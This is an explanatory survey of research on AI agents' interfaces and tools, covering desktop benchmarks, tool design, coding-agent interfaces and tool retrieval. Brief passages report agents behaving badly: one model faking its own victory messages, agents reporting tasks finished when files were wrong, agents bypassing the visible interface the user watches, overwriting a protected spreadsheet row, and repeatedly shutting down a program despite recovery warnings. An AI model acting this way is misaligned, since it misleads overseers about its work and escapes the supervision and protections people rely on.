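The 24-point gain over browsing probably overstates the mixture's advantage, because the browsing agent was weak. Two other web agents in the same comparison, AWM and SteP, scored 35.5% and 36.5%, although SteP's prompts drew on WebArena tasks. The browsing agent also ran on a different program from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

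### What screen agents can do now

Agents have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of short desktop tasks, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2% in August 2026. OSWorld 2.0 is a better guide to what remains difficult. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. A typical task requires information from email, a bank's website and old forms, and some tasks change while the agent is working.

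OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores. The stricter one is the share of tasks the agent completes in full, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses in its chart. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes, with about 27 checkpoints per task.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks at about $72 each. One reason for the low rate was the length of the tasks. The strongest models completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7, with one action per step, averaged 318 steps per task and completed 13.9% of tasks. Under the p^n formula, that corresponds to a success rate of about 99.4% per step. At 99% per step, it would complete only 4% of tasks.

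Some tasks were hard for reasons other than length. Only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were easy for agents, because some of them need quick reactions or a careful look at an image.

Steel, a leaderboard site, lists much higher scores since then.

| System | Tasks completed in full, % | Partial score, % | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Modified tasks and grading |
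| Simular Sai | 28.3 | 73.0 | $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6 | Offline subset of the tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not listed | 69.2 | Offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | 68.3 | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0 | 66.9 | August version of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | June version of the test |

The conditions differ too much for an exact ranking, but agents have clearly improved. The strongest now reach about three quarters of the checkpoints on jobs that take people hours, though they still don't fully complete most of these jobs.

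### Code, controls and pixels together

Some of the improvement comes from the interface. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research extended mixed access to the whole desktop. Their system, also called Hybrid Computer Use, lets the model choose among three channels at each step: code and the command line, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

The accessibility channel shortens the loop of observing and acting. The agent receives a condensed list of controls and can request several actions in one call, including waits between them for a condition such as a checkbox being ticked. The tool then returns a list of what changed, so the agent often doesn't need to look at the screen again.

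The software checks in two ways whether the screen has changed since the model last saw it. Before acting on a listed control, it confirms that the same control still exists. Before clicking at screen coordinates, it compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot. If they differ, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. This second check would probably miss the pop-up in the hotel task, because a pop-up that moves inside a web page doesn't rearrange the windows.

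On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 completed 35.2% of the tasks with this interface at $22.67 each, against 31.4% at $28.43 with ordinary computer use. GPT-6 Astra completed 32.4% with it, against 31.5% with CUA Driver, an existing open-source interface that also offers all three channels. The difference between those two is one task, although the partial score was 3.6 points higher with the new interface.

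Wang and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which mattered, using GPT-5.4 on the older and shorter OSWorld 1.0 rather than OSWorld 2.0.

| Set-up | Score, % | Steps | Input tokens, millions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full interface | 65.6 | 28.6 | 0.94 | $2.52 |
| Without screenshots and mouse | 66.1 | 32.2 | 0.91 | $2.45 |
| Without the accessibility channel | 62.8 | 33.3 | 1.05 | $2.82 |
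| Without the written guide to the tools | 64.0 | 33.5 | 0.96 | $2.57 |
| CUA Driver | 62.3 | 40.7 | 2.18 | $5.65 |

Removing the accessibility channel lowered the score the most. Removing screenshots made no real difference to the score but added about four steps. The researchers never removed code, so the experiment doesn't measure its contribution. The written guide's clearest effect was on malformed arguments, which led the software to reject 17.4% of accessibility and screen calls without the guide and 1.4% with it.

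Some agents still rely on screenshots. When both models could choose between channels, GPT-5.4 made 80% of its desktop calls through the accessibility channel, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% of its calls through screenshots and the mouse. Removing screenshots would presumably have hurt Claude much more than GPT-5.4.

All four models that Wang and colleagues tested scored higher with their interface than with CUA Driver. A model's starting score again predicted its gain only loosely. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weakest with CUA Driver at 54.7%, gained the most, 12.9 points. But GPT-5.4, the second weakest at 62.3%, gained 3.3 points, less than Grok 4.7, which started at 67.9% and gained 6.8.

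### Changing the interface instead of the model

People designed the interfaces in all these comparisons, but in *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model designed them. The system, Agent S4, starts with a small toolkit of Python functions and notes on when to use them. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that is small by current standards, attempts 30 invented desktop tasks with the toolkit. A second agent running the same model reads the records of those attempts, then revises the toolkit or merges two versions of it. Performance on 16 real OSWorld 2.0 tasks, hidden from the second agent, determines which versions it develops further. The process ran for 25 rounds.

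In one task, an agent had to cut a watermark off a video. With its starting toolkit, it clicked through the editing program for 87 minutes, used all 300 of its steps and scored zero. With an evolved toolkit, it wrote the edit as a project file, called a function that rendered the video without opening the program's window, and finished in less than half as many steps.

Qwen3.8-27B completed 5.6% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks with ordinary screen control and 25.9% with the evolved toolkit. Runs with the toolkit cost $1.30 per task, excluding the cost of building it. Claude Opus 4.8 had completed a smaller share of tasks at about $72 per task.

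Most of that gain seems to have come from letting the model run code directly instead of typing it through the desktop, and less of it from evolving the toolkit. On the 92 tasks not used to select the toolkit, the same model completed 15 (16.3%) with direct code execution and no toolkit, 17 (18.5%) with the starting toolkit, and 22 (23.9%) with the evolved one. When Agashe and colleagues gave the evolved toolkit to a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 18 tasks, up from 16 with the starting toolkit, a difference small enough to be chance.

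Still, a small model did better with specific functions in Agent S4, while several weaker models in CRMArena did worse with them. One likely reason is that Agent S4 provided the functions in addition to general access, so the agent could write its own code when none of them fitted. The agent could also read the functions' source code, which had helped in Salesforce's follow-up test.

A developer who controls the application can instead redesign the screen. Liu and colleagues built UI-Verse, a set of word-processor interfaces that offer the same functions through different layouts. The ordinary versions follow established usability rules for people. The revised versions add four rules for agents: important states stay visible, layouts and controls are consistent, each step forward or back has an explicit control, and help is written as short procedures. For example, the revised version has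 a button for rotating an image, which the user of the ordinary version does by dragging.

With all four rules in place, success rates rose from 13% to 59% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 12% to 54% for OpenCUA-7B, and from 21% to 61% for Agent-S3, which used GPT-5.4 Mini for planning. The models did not change, so the layout caused the gains. But the researchers wrote tasks that depended on the parts of the screen they had changed, so the gains on ordinary work would be smaller. The agents were also weak and had at most 30 steps per task. Stronger agents may already cope with unlabelled icons and dragging.

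People who compared the two versions mostly rated them equal in looks and ease of use, but they judged screenshots and sample runs and did not do the tasks themselves.

### Why keep the screen

The best argument for screens is that they work on more sites and tasks. Many WebArena tasks could not be solved through an API, and Song and colleagues had to find or prepare documentation for each site before their API agent could use it. A browsing agent can start on a new site immediately. Code is also limited because some tasks depend on how a page looks or on a control that exists only on the screen. The strongest set-ups in these studies therefore added other interfaces and usually kept the screen.

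Liu and colleagues also argue that people should be able to follow an agent's work, supervise it and step in. A person who knows a program can spot mistakes by watching an agent click through it. A script that edits the file directly is much harder to follow, and can break things that the program would have protected. In the purchasing task in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 relied more on the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, though it missed one of the approvals.

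Supervision works only if the agent works on the screen, and agents often don't. Yuan and colleagues examined 216 runs by those two models and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks. In about 14%, they extracted data that the application does not display. When an unexpected prompt appeared in LibreOffice, an office program, one agent repeatedly shut the program down and ignored its warnings about document recovery.

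## What designers change when they build a tool for a model

A tool built for a model moves part of a task from the model into ordinary code. Its designer can merge several calls into one, shorten the results, replace codes with readable names, write more useful error messages and describe the tool more clearly. Each change takes a different job away from the model, and some can backfire.

The best-known advice on building tools for models is the guidance Anthropic published in September 2025. Most of it came from repeatedly improving the company's internal tools, including tools for the workplace chat program Slack and the task manager Asana. The engineers tested the tools on tasks from their own workspace and held some tasks back for a final check. The advice is sensible, but Anthropic measured its own tools with its own models, on data that outsiders can't see. The tests also compared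 whole sets of tools, so they don't show how much any single change helped.

### Merging calls

Anthropic's `schedule_event` tool finds a free time, so the model doesn't have to read and compare several calendars itself. `get_customer_context` replaces three tools that fetch a customer's record, transactions and notes. The model copies the customer's number once instead of three times, and the code collects everything the same way on every run.

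Combining several calls into one is different from merging several tools under one name. In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) packaged the same functions in four ways. They tested nine small models, with 268 million to 20.9 billion parameters, on 81 jobs involving simulated devices and services, such as preparing a house for the night by locking the doors, switching on the cameras and setting an alarm rule.

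| Packaging | Tools in the house | Calls the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per operation | 8 | 8 |
| Tools grouped by kind of task | 4 | 3 |
| One tool for reading, one for changing | 2 | 5 |
| One tool for everything | 1 | 5 |

Four tools worked best, raising task completion by 16.4% over one tool per operation and by 33.6% over a single tool. The single tool saves the model little work, because the model still has to pick an operation for each call, as an argument value instead of a tool name. In 28.2% of runs with the single tool, the model made no tool calls.

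The best tool size probably depends on the model. *MCP-GRANITE* covers only models small enough to run on local devices. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), whose tests included Claude Opus 4.6, reports that one generic tool for sending API requests did better than a separate tool for each endpoint.

### Shortening results

The model has to find the useful part of whatever a tool returns. With a `list_contacts` tool, an agent reads a whole address book to find one person, while `search_contacts` leaves the searching to code. Anthropic also suggests a `search_logs` tool that returns the matching lines with a little surrounding text instead of the whole log.

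The tool can also leave out fields. In Anthropic's example, a tool that reads a Slack conversation returns 72 tokens in its concise form, which has only the text of the messages, and 206 in its detailed form, which adds the conversation, channel and user IDs. The agent needs those IDs to fetch the replies, so Anthropic gives the tool a `response_format` argument that lets the model choose the form it needs.

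A tool that shortens its results can leave out important information, as ReAct's Wikipedia search did. Anthropic therefore advises designers to add a note suggesting a narrower search when a tool cuts off a long result. Its coding agent, Claude Code, limits each tool result to 25,000 tokens by default.

### Readable names

Software often identifies records by long random codes, and models handle these badly. Anthropic reports that Claude became significantly more precise at retrieval when tools returned meaningful names, or even numbers counting up from 0, because it invented fewer identifiers. The tool then has to match each name or number to the right record. Names alone aren't always enough, since two customers can share one.

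Names also carry meanings that the designer may not intend. *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of how agents discover tools, relabels the parts of its world in every episode so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training. When the labels looked like words, such as "mifkand" and "varmkey", Claude Opus invented a fantasy game around them, with a "rune-sphere" that "resets the vault", and even faked its own victory messages. It still solved 24 of 40 episodes, but by brute force. A misleading name on a real tool could cause worse trouble, because a model would have no reason to suspect that a tool called `archive_customer` deletes the record.

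### Errors that lead to the next step

After a failed call, the model has to decide whether to repeat the call, change it or stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts failures by the right response. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct the argument if it was empty, and stop and tell the user if the service refused permission. Without help, models often get this wrong. After a temporary failure, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did.

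A tool's author often knows why a call failed and can put the fix in the error message. If the agent in the invoice example calls `send_payment_reminder` with "4471", the message "Invoice numbers look like INV-4471" lets it correct the call, while "Error 400" doesn't indicate what to change.

The agent's own software can add such advice when a tool lacks it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that sorts each error into one of six types, such as a missing file or a rate limit. The system fills in prewritten advice with details such as the file's path and inserts it just before the model's next turn.

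Woo and colleagues tested a similar method. Their software kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new message with the error and a sentence on what to do. On ToolMaze, a test with deliberate tool failures, success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. When the software removed the failed call and left only the new message, Llama models often stopped working on the task. The method brought no measurable gain on 24 tasks from another test, Loud/Quiet, in which some failures corrupt data without an error message.

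A program given the exact kind of fault did better than software that inferred it from the error text, which is a reason to write the advice into the tool itself. But detailed advice is not always necessary. In a study cited by Woo and colleagues, agents that write database queries did about as well with the database's raw errors as with more elaborate feedback. Advice to retry can also do harm. If `send_payment_reminder` times out, the email may already have been sent, and a second call would send it again.

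### Descriptions and example calls

An argument called `user` could take a name, an email address or a number, so Anthropic recommends the less ambiguous `user_id`. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists wrong tool choices and incorrect arguments as the most common failures, especially among tools with similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. When there are very many tools, the agent also needs a way to search for the right one.

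A tool's description should include what its developers take for granted. In an example from *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026), an agent uses an API that looks up books. When the description asks for the "full title", the agent enters *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and the call succeeds. A description can also correct a model's habit. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search, Claude kept adding "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse, until the engineers improved the description.

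*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found widespread faults in the accuracy, completeness and conciseness of tool descriptions, and in how they explained what each tool does. When several servers offered the same function, models were up to 260% more likely to choose one with a good description. This figure measures only which server the model chose, not whether it completed the task.

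Designers can add example calls to show conventions that are harder to describe. In Anthropic's example, a `create_ticket` tool for customer support, the declared format specifies that `due_date` is text but not how to write the date, when to fill in the reporter's contact details, or which deadline goes with which priority. Three example calls make these conventions clear: a critical fault with every field filled in, a feature request with only a reporter and labels, and an internal task with just a title. In Anthropic's internal tests, example calls raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. Worked examples also helped most in Salesforce's follow-up to CRMArena.

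### SWE-agent and the agent-computer interface

Many of these ideas appeared earlier in research on coding agents. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are a new kind of software user and need their own interfaces, which they called agent-computer interfaces. A person can ignore clutter on a screen, but a model has to process every token, and irrelevant text can make its work worse.

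They tested the idea on SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from Python projects. The agent must change the code so that the project's tests pass. SWE-agent kept the Linux command line, or shell, and added a few simple commands. Its search commands listed matches concisely, but if there were more than 50, they returned none and suggested a more specific search. A viewer showed 100 lines of a file at a time. An edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result, and a linter, which checks code for mistakes, rejected edits that introduced serious errors.

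Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks.

| Interface | Tasks solved, % |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| Edits without the linter | 15.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0 |
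| No worked demonstration | 16.3 |
| Plain shell, with a demonstration | 11.0 |
| Plain shell, without a demonstration | 7.3 |

The paper's headline result is that SWE-agent scored 10.7 points higher than the shell agent without a demonstration, but it scored 7 points higher than the shell agent with one. Each task is worth a third of a point, so the smaller differences in the table come from only five to nine tasks.

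The search tool that showed one match at a time copied the way people search in a text editor. Agents did worse with it than with no search tool because they stepped through every match and used up their budgets. The linter helped because failed edits tended to lead to more failed edits. Agents that set out to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit.

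The advantage over a plain shell has since largely disappeared on this kind of task. The same team later released mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only a shell, and wrote that "a lot of this is not needed at all" for newer models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of tasks with mini-swe-agent. Those 500 tasks are a different selection from Yang and colleagues' 300, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Vals AI also ran some models in more than one agent. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% with only a shell and 85.8% in Claude Code, which has dedicated tools for searching and editing. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% with only a shell and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

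But the shell runs cost two to three times as much per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 spent about four times as long on them. So the higher scores may come partly from more work on each task.

### Old and new versions of the same software

SWE-agent's designers wrote the interfaces they compared, so the results partly reflect their own ideas of what a model needs. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) avoided this by comparing old releases of desktop programs, which developers had changed over the years to suit human users. The study used four releases each of six programs: LibreOffice Writer (word processing), LibreOffice Impress (slides), Inkscape (drawing), Blender (3D), QGIS (mapping) and FreeCAD (design). It kept the agent, the 255 tasks and the checks the same and changed only the release.

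The agents wrote code that called each program's software development kit (SDK), the functions it offers to programmers, instead of using the screen. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both did better with the newest release than with the oldest on all six programs. The largest gain was on QGIS, where Haiku rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek from 41% to 69%.

In one task, the agent had to colour a map by the size of each country's economy, in bands of equal width. With QGIS 3.10, it had to work out eleven bands and assemble them from low-level calls, and it failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. QGIS 3.44 has a function that creates all the bands from a single width, and with that version the same agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

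Wu and colleagues drew three properties of a good interface from records like these:

- Discoverability: the agent can find out which operations exist and how to call them while it works.
- Granularity: the operations match what users want to do, so a goal takes few calls.
- Observability: the agent can read back what it has changed, at the same level at which it changed it.

QGIS improved in discoverability and granularity. Its function descriptions became 20% longer on average, and its toolbox of ready-made operations grew from 272 to 440. Haiku and DeepSeek seem to have benefited differently. On tasks they solved in all four releases, Haiku used 30% fewer operations with the newest release but spent as many turns exploring as before, while DeepSeek spent 31% fewer turns exploring but used slightly more operations.

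Training could also explain the gains. A model writes SDK code partly from what it learned in training, and that knowledge may fit recent releases better than old ones. The experiment can't separate this effect from the quality of the interface.

Observability hardly improved. For example, QGIS has a function that sets the angle of a map symbol but none that reads it. In 581 runs, the agent reported that it had finished although the saved file was wrong. In 416 of these, it had read the file's contents back and still missed the problem.

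### Building a better interface automatically

Wu and colleagues used the three properties to design ANIS, a system that generates a new interface for an installed program. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 finds operations in the running program, writes a command for each, and keeps only the commands whose effects survive saving and reopening the file. Where possible, the agent pairs each command that changes something with one that reads it back. This took 17 to 36 hours per program. ANIS also looks for command sequences that recur in at least three requests, and merges those that serve a common goal into one command. One such command creates a map layout with its legend, scale bar and title.

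The test had 368 tasks in eight programs, the original six plus the spreadsheet Calc and the image editor GIMP. CLI-Anything is an existing system that also generates commands for desktop programs.

| Interface | DeepSeek V4 Flash, % solved | Claude Haiku 4.5, % solved | Tokens per task (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own SDK | 68.5 | 61.4 | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4 | 15.8 | 67,000 |
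| ANIS, single operations | 72.3 | 64.9 | 22,600 |
| ANIS with merged commands | 74.5 | 67.4 | 21,200 |

The saving in tokens is much larger than the gain in success. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts works, so the scores are a weak measure of reliability. The merged commands added about two points in the full test, but ANIS had derived them from tasks in that test. On 110 tasks not used to create the commands, they raised the number solved from 64 to 67, which could be chance.

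ANIS did worse than the SDK on two programs. On FreeCAD, DeepSeek scored 96.8% with the SDK and 77.4% with ANIS. Many FreeCAD operations depend on other parts of a drawing, which made them hard for ANIS to test automatically, so it left some out. More than a quarter of its FreeCAD failures involved a missing command. Missing commands were a bigger problem for CLI-Anything, where they caused 98.7% of failures.

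DeepSeek's success rate on single operations fell from 72.3% to 60.3% when Wu and colleagues told it not to use the commands that read things back. The rate fell by 30 points in Calc but did not fall in three other programs. In one Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. Without the reading commands, it turned the chair by 180 degrees and received a message that the command had worked, but the chair still pointed the wrong way. With them, it read the chair's starting angle, worked out the right turn and checked the result.

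Official documentation did not help models the way a better interface did. Wu and colleagues gave four models a copy of each program's manual and told them to consult it when unsure. Kimi K2.5 gained 1.4 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 1.1 and 1.9 points.

### Capability and packaging

A new set of tools can change what an agent can do (capability), how it asks for the same things (packaging), or both. CRMArena changed both, because the agents that received functions lost the query languages. CLI-Anything failed mainly on capability. SWE-agent's commands mostly changed the packaging, since a shell can already search, display and edit files.

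Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, kept capability nearly constant and changed only the packaging. They compared six arrangements for coding agents:

- a shell alone
- a shell with structured tools for searching, viewing, editing and creating files
- a shell with a search tool that takes questions in plain language and passes them to a second agent running the same model
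- a shell with a tool for recording hypotheses
- a shell with a scratchpad for notes
- Python code instead of a shell

Three models attempted 65 bug-fixing problems ten times with each of six arrangements, for a total of 11,700 runs. Each model's average success rate was similar across the arrangements, but the structured tools made success more repeatable. They were the only addition that raised pass^k for all three models at every number of attempts tested.

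| Model | pass^9, shell alone | pass^9, with structured tools | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | −32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | +20% |

The weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, improved nearly fivefold, but from a very low base. With ten attempts, a problem counts as 1 towards pass^9 if the model solves it every time, 0.1 if it solves it nine times, and 0 otherwise. Together with the published scores for seven attempts, these values imply that Qwen solved one problem every time and three problems nine times with only a shell, compared with six every time and one nine times with structured tools. It therefore solved about five more of the 65 problems every time. The improvement held up when Xu and colleagues ran each problem 30 times, with scores of 0.027 for the shell and 0.087 for structured tools.

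The likely reason is that the structured tools prevent small mistakes. With only a shell, Qwen made 3.11 errors per run when interacting with the computer, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Claude. The structured tools cut Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 per run to 0.19 and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Errors such as naming a file that doesn't exist rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the structured tools report mistakes that a shell doesn't.

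The effect on cost depended on how each model used the shell. Claude and Kimi often combine several operations in one shell command, and the structured tools split that work into separate turns. Each extra turn sends the whole conversation to the model again, so they used more input tokens. Qwen already ran mostly one operation at a time, so the change added few turns and saved the ones it would have spent repairing errors.

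The other arrangements had narrower effects. With plain-language search, agents found more of the relevant files, but they also read more irrelevant ones and produced similar fixes. Python cut the number of steps by roughly 30% to 40%, because one script can do several things, but Qwen's pass^9 fell to 0.002. The scratchpad and the hypothesis tool made little difference. Models mostly used the scratchpad to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway, and they rarely recorded more than one hypothesis.

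## Finding the right tool among many

A collection with one function per operation gets very large. Of the 18,505 tools that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues made for their test, 16,837 control a single service, Microsoft's Azure cloud. Many tools also resemble one another. `send_msg_to_room` and `send_msg_to_individual` have similar names but different purposes, while `gitlab_search_all` and `gitlab_search_issues` do nearly the same thing.

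The descriptions in a large tool collection can exceed a model's context window. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* that the descriptions of the roughly 8,200 tools offered by their company, Arcade, total about 1.76 million tokens, while GPT-5.4 accepts up to 1 million. Much smaller collections can also use many tokens. Anthropic counted about 55,000 for 58 tools from five common services, before the user had typed anything. Slack's 11 tools accounted for about 21,000 of those.

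Developers can pick a short list of tools by hand, but then the agent can do only what they planned for. With tool retrieval, software instead searches the collection and shows the model a few tools at a time.

### What a long list does to a model's choices

Even when every description fits in the context, models choose less well from a longer list, a problem known as tool overload. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) gave models between 51 and all 584 of a commercial office assistant's tools. The model had one chance to pick suitable tools for each request. When the request named the tool ("send a Gmail"), models scored above 90% however many tools they had. When it didn't ("email the team about Monday's deadline"), they did much worse, and their scores fell as the list grew.

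| Model | 120 tools, all shown | 584 tools, all shown | 584 tools, best 20 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.1 | 42.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.8 | 45.9 | 55.9 |

These are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's picks that were suitable with the share of the suitable tools that it picked. They somewhat exaggerate the harm from a bigger collection, because it also contains more suitable tools, 3.2 per request at full size against 1.6 in the smallest set. A model that picks one suitable email tool scores 100% if it is the only suitable one and 50% if it is one of three, although an agent needs only one. A more practical measure is whether the model picked at least one suitable tool. GPT-5.4 did so for 69% of requests with all 584 tools in view, and for 80% with a shortlist of 20.

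*JTPRO* (2026) reports that GPT-5 picked the right tool 73.0% of the time when choosing from 500 tools and 67.7% when choosing from 1,000. But the share of calls with both the right tool and the right arguments hardly changed, from 62.7% to 62.4%.

Models given too many tools often choose a general-purpose tool when the request calls for a specific one. When GPT-5.4 could see all 584 tools, 19% of its picks were wrong for this reason. A shortlist cut this to 4%. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) found the same error in a simulated shop and phone company with 128 tools. On steps that needed one of five narrow tools, such as `split_order_shipment`, GPT-5.4 called the broad `get_order_details` 36.4% of the time.

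A model can choose the wrong tool even when it gives the right one the most weight. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each tool's description while choosing, in small open models. The correct tool had received the most attention in 80% of the failed calls. Moving or repeating its description in the prompt fixed at most 23% of the failures. This suggests that shortlists help mainly by removing tools the model would wrongly choose, at least for models of this size.

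### How tool retrieval works

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave their agents two functions in place of the whole collection, `find_tools` to search it and `call_tool` to run what the search returned. The process has five steps:

1. Before the agent starts, software collects each tool's name, description and arguments, and adds the name of the service it belongs to.
2. An embedding model turns each of these entries into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
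3. When the agent needs a tool, it calls `find_tools` with a short query such as "send a message to a user".
4. The embedding model turns the query into a vector q, and software compares it with the vector d of every tool. The measure is cosine similarity, q·d / (|q||d|), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.
5. The function returns the full descriptions of the most similar tools, five unless the agent asks for another number. The agent picks one and runs it through `call_tool`.

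The agent can search again at any time, and it often has to. In one run, the agent found the tool for sending a message, saw that it required the recipient's username, and searched for a tool to look that up. GPT-5 often found such gaps by reading the argument list, while GPT-4.1 usually found them only after a call had failed.

Searching once, with the user's own request as the query, works badly on longer jobs, because a request describes an outcome and a tool's description covers one operation. In one Azure task, the user complains that a to-do list app is stuck at "Loading list items". To fix it, the agent has to list the web apps, read a container's logs, look up a database account, change a setting in it and restart the app. Hardly any of these steps appear in the complaint. With each task's text as the query, the top 20 results contained only 16.2% of the tools the researchers had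 marked as needed. GPT-4.1 found 44.9% with its own queries, although it retrieved only 13.5 tools per task.

The search method also matters. Gillespie and Perry made their shortlists with an embedding model. When they matched keywords instead, using a standard method called BM25, GPT-5.4 scored 32.8, almost ten points lower than with no search, because office tools share so much vocabulary. Embedding search can also do worse than no search. Kher and colleagues used it to rank 46 tools by how closely each description matched the conversation, then showed the model the top ten. Grok 4.20 picked the right tool 35.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% when it saw all 46.

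Retrieval also gets harder as the library grows. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports that the F1 score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 0.573 to 0.520 when the library grew from 4,000 tools to 8,000, even though the model could search several times. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, raised the score at 8,000 tools to 0.643.

### Browser, search or exactly the right tools

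TheMCPCompany, the test by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, separates finding a tool from using it. It simulates a small software company with a code-hosting site, a chat program, a file server and a project tracker. Six models attempted 175 office tasks under three conditions. The agent had a text-based browser in the first, tool search in the second, and exactly the tools the task needed in the third. The researchers picked these tools by hand, 6.5 per task on average. All the agents could also run code and shell commands. Half of each score came from checkpoints, and the agent got the other half only if it finished the task.

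| Model | Browser | Tool search | Right tools given | Needed tools found by search, % | Failed tool calls with search, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 69.7 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 | 32.1 | 49.3 | 32.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7 | 37.1 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 29.7 |
| o3 | 30.5 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 53.1 | 13.0 |

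On average, agents scored 13.79 points higher than with the browser when they had the right tools, and 5.39 points higher when they had to search for them. The tools also cut costs by $2.29 per task with the right tools and $2.06 with search, because the agents no longer had to read whole web pages. For GPT-5, the cost fell from $2.20 to $0.85 with search.

GPT-5-mini's results show most clearly that finding tools and using them are different abilities. It scored 17 points below GPT-5 with a browser and 20 below with search, but only 5 below when both models had the right tools. So it could use specific tools nearly as well as a much stronger model, but it was worse at finding them. It retrieved more tools per task than GPT-5 (20.2 against 15.3) but found fewer of the ones it needed. More than a fifth of its tool calls failed.

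Switching the search engine to a better embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding 4B, raised GPT-4.1's score from 37.1 to 41.4 but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 32.1 to 30.5. GPT-5-mini probably struggled to know what to search for.

Two things complicate this reading. First, the share of needed tools found is a rough measure, since there is often more than one way to do a task. GPT-5 found under 60% of the marked tools and still scored within about two points of what it scored when given all of them. Second, a short list of exactly the right tools reveals part of the plan. An agent that has only a tool for direct messages can't post in a public channel by mistake, so some of the 17 points GPT-5-mini gained over search may have come from this hint.

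The researchers' analysis of GPT-4.1 supports the same conclusion. They examined the 24 tasks that it solved when given the right tools but failed when it had to search for them. It gave up on only three because it couldn't find a tool. In eight, it settled for a tool that looked relevant and drifted from the instructions, for example by posting in a channel and tagging the person it should have messaged directly. In 12 others, it found the right tools but didn't follow the instructions, for example by deleting only some of the repositories it had to delete. The researchers suspect that the extra text from searching distracted the model. Chance may also explain some of the failures, since the published success rates imply that GPT-4.1 solved nine tasks with search that it failed when given the right tools.

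The Azure tasks were harder. Ten simple ones each required a single action, such as deleting a particular virtual machine. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved nine of these, o3 solved six, GPT-4.1 five and GPT-5-mini two. No model solved more than one of the seven complex tasks.

In one of the complex tasks, a to-do app was broken because its database used a different version of its interface from the one the app expected. GPT-5 never found the tool for reading the app's logs, guessed that the problem was access to stored passwords, and kept changing settings until its budget ran out. Opus 4.1 found the mismatch but changed the app's settings instead of the database's, so the app stayed broken. Only GPT-5's failure was mainly a failure to find the right tool. No run of these tasks gave the models the right tools from the start, so the results can't show how much improving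 search would have helped. There were also only seven tasks, and all the models date from 2025.

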